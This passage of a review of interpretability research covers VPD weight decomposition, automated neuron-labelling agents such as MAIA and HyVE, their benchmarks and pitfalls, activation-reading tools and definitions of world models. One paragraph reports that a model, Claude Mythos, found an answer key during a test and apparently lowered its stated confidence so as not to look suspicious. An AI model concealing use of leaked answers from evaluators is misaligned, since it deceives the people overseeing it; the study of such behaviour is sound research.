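This strictness rules out a trivial decomposition with one component for each text in the training data, built to produce the right output on that text. If we kept only the matching component each time, we would reproduce the network perfectly and learn nothing about it. Under the stricter test, components built for other texts would spoil the output when their masks were above 0. The strictness also means that explanations of two inputs should still hold when someone combines them.

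Random masks would quickly expose A and B, with an average error of about 1.7. They are much worse at detecting small errors that can add up. For example, suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0, and half contribute +0.1 and half −0.1. With random masks, the errors mostly cancel, and a typical error is about 0.3. Keeping all the positive subcomponents and removing all the negative ones gives an error of 5, but random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

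Bushnaq and colleagues say they underestimated this problem until they tried SPD on language models. VPD therefore adds adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser adjusts $r$ to make the masked output as wrong as possible while the subcomponents and their importances are trained against it.

An optimiser that could choose new masks for each text would be too strict, though. The 100 small contributions might be harmless interference from superposition, which normally cancels out. We would want to call them unimportant, but the worst masks would still ruin the output. VPD's optimiser therefore has to use the same masks across many texts. Random interference has different signs on different texts, so masks that exploit it on one text should have little effect on the next, while a real flaw in the decomposition keeps showing up.

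### The five loss terms

Bushnaq and colleagues train the subcomponents and the importance function together on a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

| Term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ | Changes in the output under the worst masks found | Faithfulness in the worst case |
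| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}}$ | Changes in the output under random masks | Faithfulness on average, and steadier early training |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ | The sum of $g^p$ over subcomponents | Few important parts per input |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$ | Subcomponents that are important very often | Splitting parts that do several jobs |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ | The squared size of the remainder | Parts that add up to the real weights |

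The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the third term closer to a count. The fourth term, which is new in VPD, is proportional to $s \log_2(1 + s)$, where $s$ is the sum of $g^p$ for one subcomponent over a batch of text.

Suppose one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs and is fully important at eight positions, four for each job. Splitting it into one subcomponent per job leaves the third term unchanged, since $4 + 4 = 8$. But the fourth term falls from $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ to $2 \times 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$, so training now favours the split.

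### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average token needed 205 of them.

That list is short, but using only those subcomponents makes the model somewhat less accurate. The original model had a loss of 2.71 and the full set of subcomponents had 2.72, so little was missing from the sum. With random masks the loss was 2.84. With only the subcomponents whose importance was above 0, it was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The 205 subcomponents therefore leave out much of what the model learned later.

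The worst-case results are less reassuring. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 when the optimiser took 20 steps to find bad masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore severely change the model's predictions. Some of this may be the harmless kind of interference, but the researchers also think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

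When transcoders trained on the same model replaced all four MLP blocks at once, they raised the loss more than VPD did for the same number of active units. This held for all three ways of counting active units. But the comparison favoured VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on the output of each layer.

When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD lost its overall lead. The best transcoders did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained in, but far worse under others. For example, some were trained with the original model's activations as input to every layer. When their inputs instead contained the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 3. VPD's loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors, which improves the score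 without making the explanation more faithful.

VPD's clearest advantage over transcoders was in feature splitting, where a larger transcoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features per layer, 57% of the features in use had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times as large. For VPD, with the same eightfold increase, the figure was 2.7%. Giving VPD more subcomponents hardly changed how many it used. VPD's training eliminates narrow duplicates because the masks keep switching them on where they don't apply.

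Yet VPD doesn't always find the same parts when run with different random seeds. The best-matching directions between runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. When whole subcomponents were matched, using both directions together, the similarity was only 0.28. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. That would fit the many valid explanations Méloux and colleagues found for tiny networks, but the low agreement could also mean that VPD's training hasn't found the best decomposition.

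### Attention across heads

Most work on attention treats each head as a unit, although several heads can share one computation. VPD splits the query and key matrices of a whole layer at once, so a subcomponent can span all the heads. Within head $h$, the matrix that determines attention scores becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$W_{QK}^{h} = \sum_{c,c'} v_{Q,c}\left(u_{Q,c}^{h} \cdot u_{K,c'}^{h}\right) v_{K,c'}^{\top}$$

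Here $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. (The formula leaves out the model's adjustment for the distance between tokens.) One can then compute how much each pair adds to each head's attention.

In the model's second layer, one head gives most of its attention to the previous token, and several others attend to it less strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to a single pair of subcomponents, a query subcomponent that is important on 96.7% of tokens and a key subcomponent that is important on 99.8%. In several heads, the pair acts most strongly at short distances. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents changed average attention very little. This intervention is much better evidence that the heads share a computation than the fact that the weights spread over several heads.

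The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text. A more selective pair links forms of "to be" and similar verbs to an earlier "it", mainly in two heads. This rule is crude and also picks up an unrelated "it" from a previous sentence.

A query part that is important almost everywhere could still combine several mechanisms. A comment under the forum announcement of VPD acknowledges that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model uses all of them at every position. Their importance values would never differ, so the method couldn't use those values to separate them.

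### Six subcomponents or 150?

The adversarial test changes which circuit a search finds. After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction, first without the adversarial test and then with it.

Without it, six subcomponents were enough. Four carry information about "princess" to the position of "lost", and two detect the verb and favour a pronoun. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, well above the original model's. But it fell below 0.0005 when an optimiser chose masks for the subcomponents outside this circuit, which most researchers would be happy with.

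When the search included the adversarial test, the circuit had 150 subcomponents, and the probability under the worst masks was 0.443. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but they don't include whatever normally suppresses competing predictions. The corresponding six for "The prince lost" produced "his" even on the princess prompt, which suggests that "his" is the model's default.

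A second prompt shows how plain masking can mislead. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents from the full model at that position cut this to 0.015. Removing them from the circuit, when everything outside it was already off, left the probability close to 1. Someone relying on the second test would wrongly conclude that these subcomponents don't matter.

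Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the earlier work that finds circuits by switching parts off. If so, many published circuits can produce a behaviour but leave out most of what the model uses. But the larger circuits are harder to read, and the researchers followed only the main paths through their 150 subcomponents.

### Changing an emoticon by hand

If a subcomponent is a mechanism, editing it should change one behaviour and leave the others unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face.

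The edit worked, with some side effects. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. When matched for success with emoticons, a LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text than the hand edit, but did worse on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had several subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The experiment supports the label of one subcomponent, but provides little evidence about how often such edits would succeed.

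*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, trained chosen subcomponents instead of rewriting them by hand. Its author got better results after switching to the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German.

### Does it work on larger models?

The forum post announcing VPD called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026), a paper by a rival team, casts doubt on this. The team applied VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models and scored it with an intruder test, in which a language model sees five texts, four of which activate a component, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.20.

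| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder variant | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

ASPD, the team's own method, ties each rank-one component to one feature of the activations, and the component is active only when that feature is. It also trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, rather than the final output many layers later. When Cao and colleagues added this local training signal to VPD, VPD's intruder scores rose only slightly.

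They also removed the components with the greatest effect on a chosen feature and measured how much of the resulting change fell on that feature. In Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as random removal of the same number of components, while VPD's were no better targeted than random removal.

These numbers come from a competitor's runs of a method that needs careful tuning, so they don't prove that VPD can't scale. In the small Goodfire model, VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders on an intruder test once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried the same threshold on the larger models, but the scores stayed near chance. So far, nobody has shown that VPD works on a model of useful size.

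ASPD also leaves out the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, because adding it to related methods had mixed or negative effects on the team's scores. But a cancelling pair like A and B wouldn't show up in those scores. ASPD shows that a matrix in an 8-billion-parameter model can have readable rank-one parts, but it doesn't show that those parts pass VPD's faithfulness test.

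Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. They found components that matched parts of the known circuit for identifying a sentence's indirect object. Removing one query component and one key component from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern of a head in that circuit.

### Limits of rank-one parts

Compute is one obstacle to scaling. The function that predicts causal importance is an eight-layer transformer. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Nobody has interpreted this second network. The masks test its predictions, but only on the combinations produced by the random draws and the optimiser.

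Bushnaq and colleagues also list six settings that usually need tuning when VPD is applied to a new model. The weight on causal importance is among the most sensitive. If it is too high, the reconstruction collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. Unlike APD, VPD does not require researchers to fix the number of active components in advance, but they still influence that number through this weight.

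The method also assumes that a rank-one matrix is simple, which can fail in two ways. A single subcomponent can do two unrelated jobs, one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative, as a neuron can. The fourth loss term discourages this, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a general measure of computational simplicity. One mechanism may also need many ranks, as with the 50 subcomponents that SPD found in the toy output matrix. VPD can group subcomponents that are important at the same positions, but this misses mechanisms whose parts work at different positions, as the query and key of an induction head may.

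Even a perfect set of subcomponents would not be a complete list of heuristics, because an if-then rule in an MLP block needs a part that reads, a nonlinearity, and a part that writes, and each subcomponent belongs to only one matrix. How subcomponents combine at the nonlinearity is still largely unexplored, so VPD's graphs show which subcomponents influenced which, but not the function that connects them. Another commenter on the announcement doubted that transformers are sparse enough for any short and complete account, but thought small ones might be.

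### Training with few weights from the start

Developers can train a model to be easier to take apart, instead of decomposing a finished one. Sharkey and colleagues treat this as a separate line of research. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of a model's weights to be exactly zero during training, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed the parts of the model that a given task didn't need.

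Circuits are easier to trace when each unit has fewer inputs. Going two steps back from a single neuron means following about 590,000 routes if every unit reads 768 values, but only 16 if each unit has four non-zero inputs. The circuits that remained often contained neurons with recognisable meanings and few connections between them.

At a given size, making the weights sparser made the models easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the OpenAI researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model's circuits also may not match those of an ordinary model that does the same task, so finding them doesn't explain the models already in use. The researchers reported only preliminary results on adapting their method to existing dense models.

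## How do language model agents label and sort the components?

Every way of splitting a model produces a long list of unlabeled parts. Qwen3-32B, the model in Cammarata's neuron audit, has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, about 1.64 million in total. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a human expert describe 100 neurons, which took 3.6 minutes each. At that speed, one person would need about 98,000 hours, or roughly 50 working years, to describe just one pole of each neuron in Qwen3-32B.

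Language models do the job for much less. Choi and colleagues labelled both poles of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 21,000 dollars, or 4.6 cents per neuron. At the same price per neuron, labelling Qwen3-32B would cost about 75,000 dollars, plus the cost of running it to find texts that activate its neurons. Sparse autoencoder features can be even cheaper to label. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost 1,300 dollars with an open model and 8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But there are also more features to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) predicts that the largest open models will need hundreds of millions of labels, or even billions.

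These prices are for labels that nobody has tested by experiment, and an agent that runs experiments costs more. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports spending 65 dollars on 100 neurons from one image network and 116 dollars on 100 neurons from another. At those rates, a model with as many neurons as Qwen3-32B would cost between 1.1 and 1.9 million dollars. It therefore makes sense to label every component with the cheaper method and use these agents only on components that seem to matter.

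### Explain, simulate, score

Most cheap labelling descends from the 2023 project that Cammarata started, which OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* summarises. It has three steps. An explainer model reads the texts that activate a neuron most and writes a short description. A simulator model, which sees only the description, then predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a text, on a scale from 0 to 10. If it gives the number $k$ a probability of $p_i(k)$ at token $i$, the simulated activation is

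$$s_i = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p_i(k)$$

The description's score is the correlation between the simulated activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(a_i-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2}}$$

Suppose a neuron's activations on "flights to Denver were late" are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0. The description "places in Colorado" leads the simulator to predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, for a score of 0.97. The description "travel in the United States" leads it to predict 5, 0, 5, 0 and 0, for a score of 0.53.

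OpenAI explained all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 this way. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Choi and colleagues did better, partly by sampling 25 descriptions per neuron and keeping the highest-scoring one. One neuron responds to the letters "ab" inside words such as "stab" and "LAB". A description about stability scored 0.08, one about capital letters scored 0.28, and one about the fragment "ab" scored 0.86.

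On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human expert's scored 0.55. This comparison slightly favours the automatic descriptions, because the researchers had fine-tuned the simulator on descriptions from a similar explainer. With an ordinary simulator, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.38 and the expert's 0.34.

A poor label can still score well. For each neuron, the test used the 20 texts that activated it most and only five random ones, so it barely measures how well the label describes moderate activations. Choi and colleagues found that neurons with a large influence on a behaviour are sometimes only moderately active.

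### What an agent adds

Suppose every image that strongly activates a neuron shows a dog in a bow tie. The neuron may detect dogs, bow ties or the combination, and more images of the same kind won't show which. Someone has to test the neuron on images of a dog without a bow tie and a child wearing one.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that makes its own test images. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a model that reads text and images, to write Python programs that call a set of tools. One tool returns the 15 images that activate a neuron most. Others generate new images from a description or edit existing ones, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse. MAIA states a hypothesis, then repeatedly tests it on such images and revises it before giving an answer. To limit confirmation bias, it can also have a fresh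 copy of GPT-4V describe what a group of images has in common, without giving it the hypothesis.

The researchers tested the labels by checking how well they predicted each neuron's activation. For each neuron, they pooled 42 image descriptions, some written to fit the labels from MAIA, human experts and an older captioning system, and others written not to fit them. A language model then picked the seven descriptions that best matched each label and the seven that matched it least, and the researchers measured the neuron's activation on images made from those descriptions. Pooling helps expose incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but the label mentions only trains, images of dogs may end up in the group that should leave the neuron inactive.

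MAIA's labels predicted activations better than the captioning system's and often about as well as the experts'. But Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human guidance, because it tended to look for evidence that confirmed its hypotheses and to draw conclusions from a few images. In the runs for *Beyond Top Activations*, it also failed to produce any description at the first attempt for about 10 of 100 neurons in one network and 20 of 100 in the other.

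Later agents kept the loop but changed the tools. The one in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) writes free-form code and can reuse results from its earlier experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses one agent to direct others that extract features from a language model and explain them. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a version of MAIA, with up to 25 rounds to label a visual concept.

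### One full loop

In a language model, an agent can also intervene on the component itself. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built the agent HyVE ("hypothesize, validate, explain") in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* One of its targets was a layer-16 attention head in Llama-3-8B that belongs to a known circuit for sums of three numbers, written "A+B+C=". The analysis below used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model.

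1. **Observation.** At the last position, the head attends mostly to C, with some attention on the marker that begins the text. HyVE may not intervene at this stage.
2. **Hypothesis.** The head is the main carrier of C to the last position, so removing it should lower accuracy significantly.
3. **Test.** HyVE removed the head, and accuracy didn't fall. It recorded the hypothesis as refuted.
4. **Revised hypothesis.** The head is a backup. Removing it alone should do nothing, but it should matter once two stronger carriers of C are gone.
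5. **Second test.** HyVE removed all three heads, and accuracy fell well below its level with only the two stronger heads removed.

The researchers' own measurements are consistent with this finding. Accuracy was 41% without the two stronger heads and 12% without all three. A labeller that stopped after the first step would have correctly identified the head's subject but misjudged its importance.

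HyVE must write down the expected result before it runs a test and treat an ambiguous result as a refutation. It can try up to three hypotheses per component, and it has five attempts per stage to produce working code. If all three hypotheses fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

### A benchmark with known answers

Labels for the Llama circuit can only be checked against what researchers have worked out about it. For their main test, AgenticInterpBench, Khan and colleagues used transformers whose circuits come from short programs, so each component's job can be read off the program. One program outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. A compiler turns each program into a transformer, and training then produces a second transformer with the same circuit but more natural-looking weights. The benchmark has 84 such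 circuits with 163 components, about two per circuit on average and at most ten.

An agent receives the circuit and a few example inputs and outputs. It has to explain each component with one of five tags and a short description, and work out what the whole circuit does. The tags are indicator (detects a property of one input), aggregator (summarises several positions), router (copies from one position to another), mapper (transforms a single value) and combiner (merges several signals).

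| Score from 0 to 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the task | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Two language models judged the descriptions and the accounts of the task, and the lower of their scores counted.

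The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because a component's type narrows down its tag. In this benchmark, every attention head is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP block has one of the other three tags. Labeling all heads aggregators and all MLP blocks mappers, without any experiment, would get 104 of the 163 components right, or 64%. Agents can also partly guess the accounts of the task from the examples. Claude Code, a general coding agent, matched HyVE on these accounts over 31 circuits, although it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases and never loaded the model in four. The component descriptions are the hardest to guess, and the best score on them is 0.59.

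With the three commercial models, HyVE's hypotheses nearly always fitted its observations, but its tests were weaker. One description of the head that computes the fraction of "x" tokens was right about the fraction but wrongly added that the head attends more to "x" than to other tokens. The head attends evenly to all positions up to the current one. The agent had planned to ablate the head and see whether the fractions changed, but they would change whether the head attended evenly or attended more to "x".

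Human raters gave GPT-5.4's test designs the highest average score, 1.71 out of 2, but almost half of its code failed. Common mistakes were wrong array shapes and positions off by one because of the start-of-text marker. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but better code won't help if a test would give the same result under both hypotheses.

Removing the validation stage lowered the descriptions' quality scores by only 0.01 to 0.07, so most of the score came from observing the component and making a good first guess. Validation is still worth doing because without it nobody can tell which guesses are good.

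On the Llama circuit, the ranking changed. The researchers had left in four components that seem to point to the answer but have little causal effect. Of the ten components, HyVE explained eight correctly and two partly with Claude, and six correctly and three partly with GPT-5.4. With Gemini, which had produced the best descriptions in the benchmark, it got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal correlated with the answer for a cause. The last MLP block carries such a signal. A logit lens on its output puts the correct answer among the top five candidates for 57% of prompts, yet removing the block lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Ten components are a small sample, but they show that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good explanations of an ordinary model.

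### When agreement with experts misleads

For circuits in ordinary models, an agent's explanations can be checked against published ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for six published analyses, using an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component and agreed with the experts fairly often. A version that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well, so either the extra experiments added little or comparing final answers doesn't measure what they add.

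The researchers found several reasons to distrust the comparison, including that some published labels were doubtful. For example, experts had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent disagreed. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them, so marking the agent wrong would have penalized it for being careful.

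The underlying model may also have memorised the answer. When asked directly, Claude listed the heads in GPT-2's circuit for identifying a sentence's indirect object, and their functions, without running any experiments. GPT-5, which judged the agreement, recalled parts of the paper describing that circuit. This was hard to notice from the agent's work because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, rarely used the paper's terms, and still made mistakes. For other circuits, Claude could guess plausible functions from the task alone.

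To see how much the agent relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy dropped substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so memory can't fully explain the agent's accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed below 0.7, and the reason is less clear. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to one name, the name still gets at least 0.45 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a careful reader could spot the pattern. The agent may have done so, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

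They also propose a test that needs no human labels. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. The researchers swap the matrices that determine where the heads attend (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what the heads write (OV). The distance between two heads is then

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

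where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the swap moves the next-token probabilities and is 0 if nothing changes. An agent that groups heads by function should put heads with small distances together. The silhouette score measures this for each head as

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$ scores 0.67, and one with the two values reversed scores −0.67.

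Across five circuits, the agent's groups scored better than random groups but mostly worse than the experts' groups. Random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's results varied a lot between runs, and researchers could use the score to help choose the most coherent run.

The swap test checks how an agent groups heads but not how it describes them, so an agent could pass with correct groups and wrong descriptions. Two heads that barely affect the model's output on the chosen prompts will also look interchangeable, even if they do different things on other prompts. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

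### From labels to classes

A million labels are too many for anyone to read, however good they are. OpenAI sorted its labels by turning each explanation into a vector, clustering the vectors, and having GPT-4 name each cluster (quoted in Willison, 2023). This groups neurons by subject, such as punctuation, but doesn't separate them by role. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might add one to a count of sentences. A method that uses only activations would give the neuron the same label in either case.

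To find a world model, researchers need to know the role. Three classes are useful, and each calls for a different experiment:

| Class | Example at a full stop | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Input detector | Active at any full stop | Change the earlier text. The activation should stay the same. |
| State tracker | Activation depends on the number of sentences so far | Add a sentence much earlier. The activation should change although the nearby words don't. |
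| Output promoter | Raises the logits of capitalised words | Remove the component. Those words should become less likely. |

The classes overlap. For example, the arithmetic neuron for results between 150 and 180 both detects that range and promotes it. Recording the outcome of each experiment is better than forcing every component into one class. The benchmark's tags only partly match the three classes. An indicator is an input detector, and the aggregator that computes a running fraction is a simple state tracker, but no tag is specific to output promoters.

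A polysemantic neuron should be split by meaning before it is sorted. *NeuronScope* (2026) clusters the texts that activate a neuron and has agents explain each cluster separately. For example, one neuron's texts may divide into a cluster about causes and another about uses of prepositions.

### How errors add up

Suppose 1,000 of the 1.64 million neurons in Qwen3-32B track some state of interest. A cheap labeller finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its list contains 900 real trackers and about 16,400 false ones, so only one entry in 19 is right. If an agent then rechecks the whole list with the same error rates, 810 real trackers and 164 false ones remain, and 83% of the list is right. At about a dollar per neuron, the recheck would cost about $17,000.

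The calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of the labeller's. If both are language models that look at the same top-activating texts, they may well make mistakes on the same neurons, so the second check should use different evidence, such as an ablation.

An explanation of a whole circuit is more likely to contain a mistake than a single label. If each label independently has a 95% chance of being right, a circuit with 20 labels has only a 36% chance of having them all right. HyVE also includes the components it has already explained in the prompt for the next one, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. Khan and colleagues recommend leaving failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers.

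Small inaccuracies in the descriptions can also add up. They mostly cancel if their signs are random, as with the subcomponents that VPD treats as unimportant. But if 200 descriptions are each wrong about their neuron's effect on a logit by 0.05 in the same direction, the total is off by 10, enough to change almost any prediction. A single explainer that tends to write overly broad descriptions could produce such errors, and they wouldn't show up as low scores for individual neurons.

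### Models that put activations into words

Some researchers train a language model to describe what an activation vector contains, instead of labeling components. The earliest example in Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* is LatentQA, which answers questions about another model's activations. Activation oracles extend this approach to a wider range of questions and are trained on about a million examples. Predictive concept decoders first reduce the activations to 16 active concepts and answer from those alone, so a reader can see which concepts an answer depended on.

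A natural language autoencoder uses one model to turn an activation vector into text and another to try to rebuild the vector from the text alone, so it doesn't need questions with known answers. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must have carried most of the information. But the text can still contain false details, since the second model can learn to ignore them.

Anthropic used such a tool on its model Claude Mythos, which had come across an answer key during a test, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the tool's description of the activations, the model would give the correct answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious. The model did give a correct answer with low confidence, which supports the predicted behavior but is weaker evidence for the reason.

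These tools are quick and can report on a whole vector without anyone labeling its parts, but they don't identify which components wrote the information or which later ones use it. On the Dallas prompt, an oracle might correctly report "Texas" without revealing how the model got from Dallas to Texas. The oracle is also a neural network that nobody has explained, and Astral Codex Ten warns that it tends to guess when it lacks the information. Barez calls such systems read-only and proposes using them to suggest hypotheses, which an agent would then test on particular components. So far this is a research plan without results.

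Language models may also learn to read mechanisms directly from weights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reports on a November 2026 paper which found that frontier models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, can interpret and modify a model's raw weights when given them as text. Weights are part of the mechanism, unlike activations, so this could reveal the rules a model uses as well as what its activations represent. However, the weights have to fit in a prompt, and a single neuron in Qwen3-32B has 15,360 of them.

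## What counts as a world model, and how is one found?

The programme's third task is to find the components that build and use a representation of the outside world. Researchers have used the term "world model" for things as different as a single neuron that tracks the sentiment of a text and a full simulator of an environment, so they need to define the term before they can test whether a network has one.

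### A definition that experiments can test

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition based on probing. They start from a world $W$, which produces the inputs $X$ through some process of observation $\alpha$. They then cut the network at a layer with activations $Z$. The computation before the cut is $f_1$ and the computation after it, which produces the output $Y$, is $f_2$:

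$$W \xrightarrow{\ \alpha\ } X \xrightarrow{\ f_1\ } Z \xrightarrow{\ f_2\ } Y$$

The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two simple functions, $\varphi$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the activations to $M$, such that

$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

In other words, reading the state from the activations gives the same answer as looking at the world.

A lamp has one button, and a network reads logs such as "press, wait, press, press, look" and has to predict the next word, "bright" or "dark". If the lamp is off at first, three presses leave it on. Here $M$ is the lamp's state, $\varphi$ gets that state by looking at the lamp, and $g$ could be a linear probe. Both functions have to be simple, because a complicated $g$ could count the presses itself and find the lamp's state in almost any network. For $\varphi$, "simple" often means that people can describe it,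 which Li and colleagues admit is vague.

Some trivial cases still fit, so they add further conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function gets $M$ from the input | A state already laid out in the data |
| Emergent | No equally simple function gets $M$ from the output | A state that the task forces the network to report |
| Causal | $M$ determines some aspect of the output | A state that is readable but unused |
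| Causally complete | $M$ determines the whole output | A state that explains only part of the behaviour |

The lamp meets the first condition, since no linear function of the log separates odd numbers of presses from even ones. A lift that goes up and down one floor at a time fails it. If the log records each move, the current floor is the starting floor plus the ups minus the downs, which is a linear function of the log. A probe could therefore find the floor in the activations even if the network had only copied its input.

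The lamp also meets the second condition while the network is still reading presses, because the network's predictions at that stage don't reveal whether the lamp is on. The lamp would fail this condition if the network were trained to report the lamp's state after every press.

For the causal condition, let $h$ pick out one aspect of the output. There must be a function $\varphi_2$ with

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

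and Li and colleagues recommend testing this on edited activations as well as natural ones. Their example is a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and had one neuron that tracked the reviewer's mood. Fixing the neuron at 0 produced negative text, and fixing it at 1 produced positive text. The neuron is a causal world model but not a complete one, since mood alone doesn't determine the next character. They expect completeness only in small networks, such as those trained on modular addition. In general-purpose models, they suspect that the most anyone will find is local world models, which work for some inputs and not others.

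Real networks satisfy these equations only approximately, and Li and colleagues think many may combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics. They would take a rough fit as evidence that a world model explains part of a network's behaviour. They do not think perfect behaviour is enough for a system to count as having a world model. A lookup table could predict every board in noughts and crosses from the list of moves, but they see no use in saying that it models the game.

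### Matching structure, and using it

Philosophers have worked on a similar question about brains. Many hold that an internal structure represents an external one if the relations among the internal states match the relations among the things represented, and the system uses that match to succeed at something. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) calls the first condition structural isomorphism and the second exploitation.

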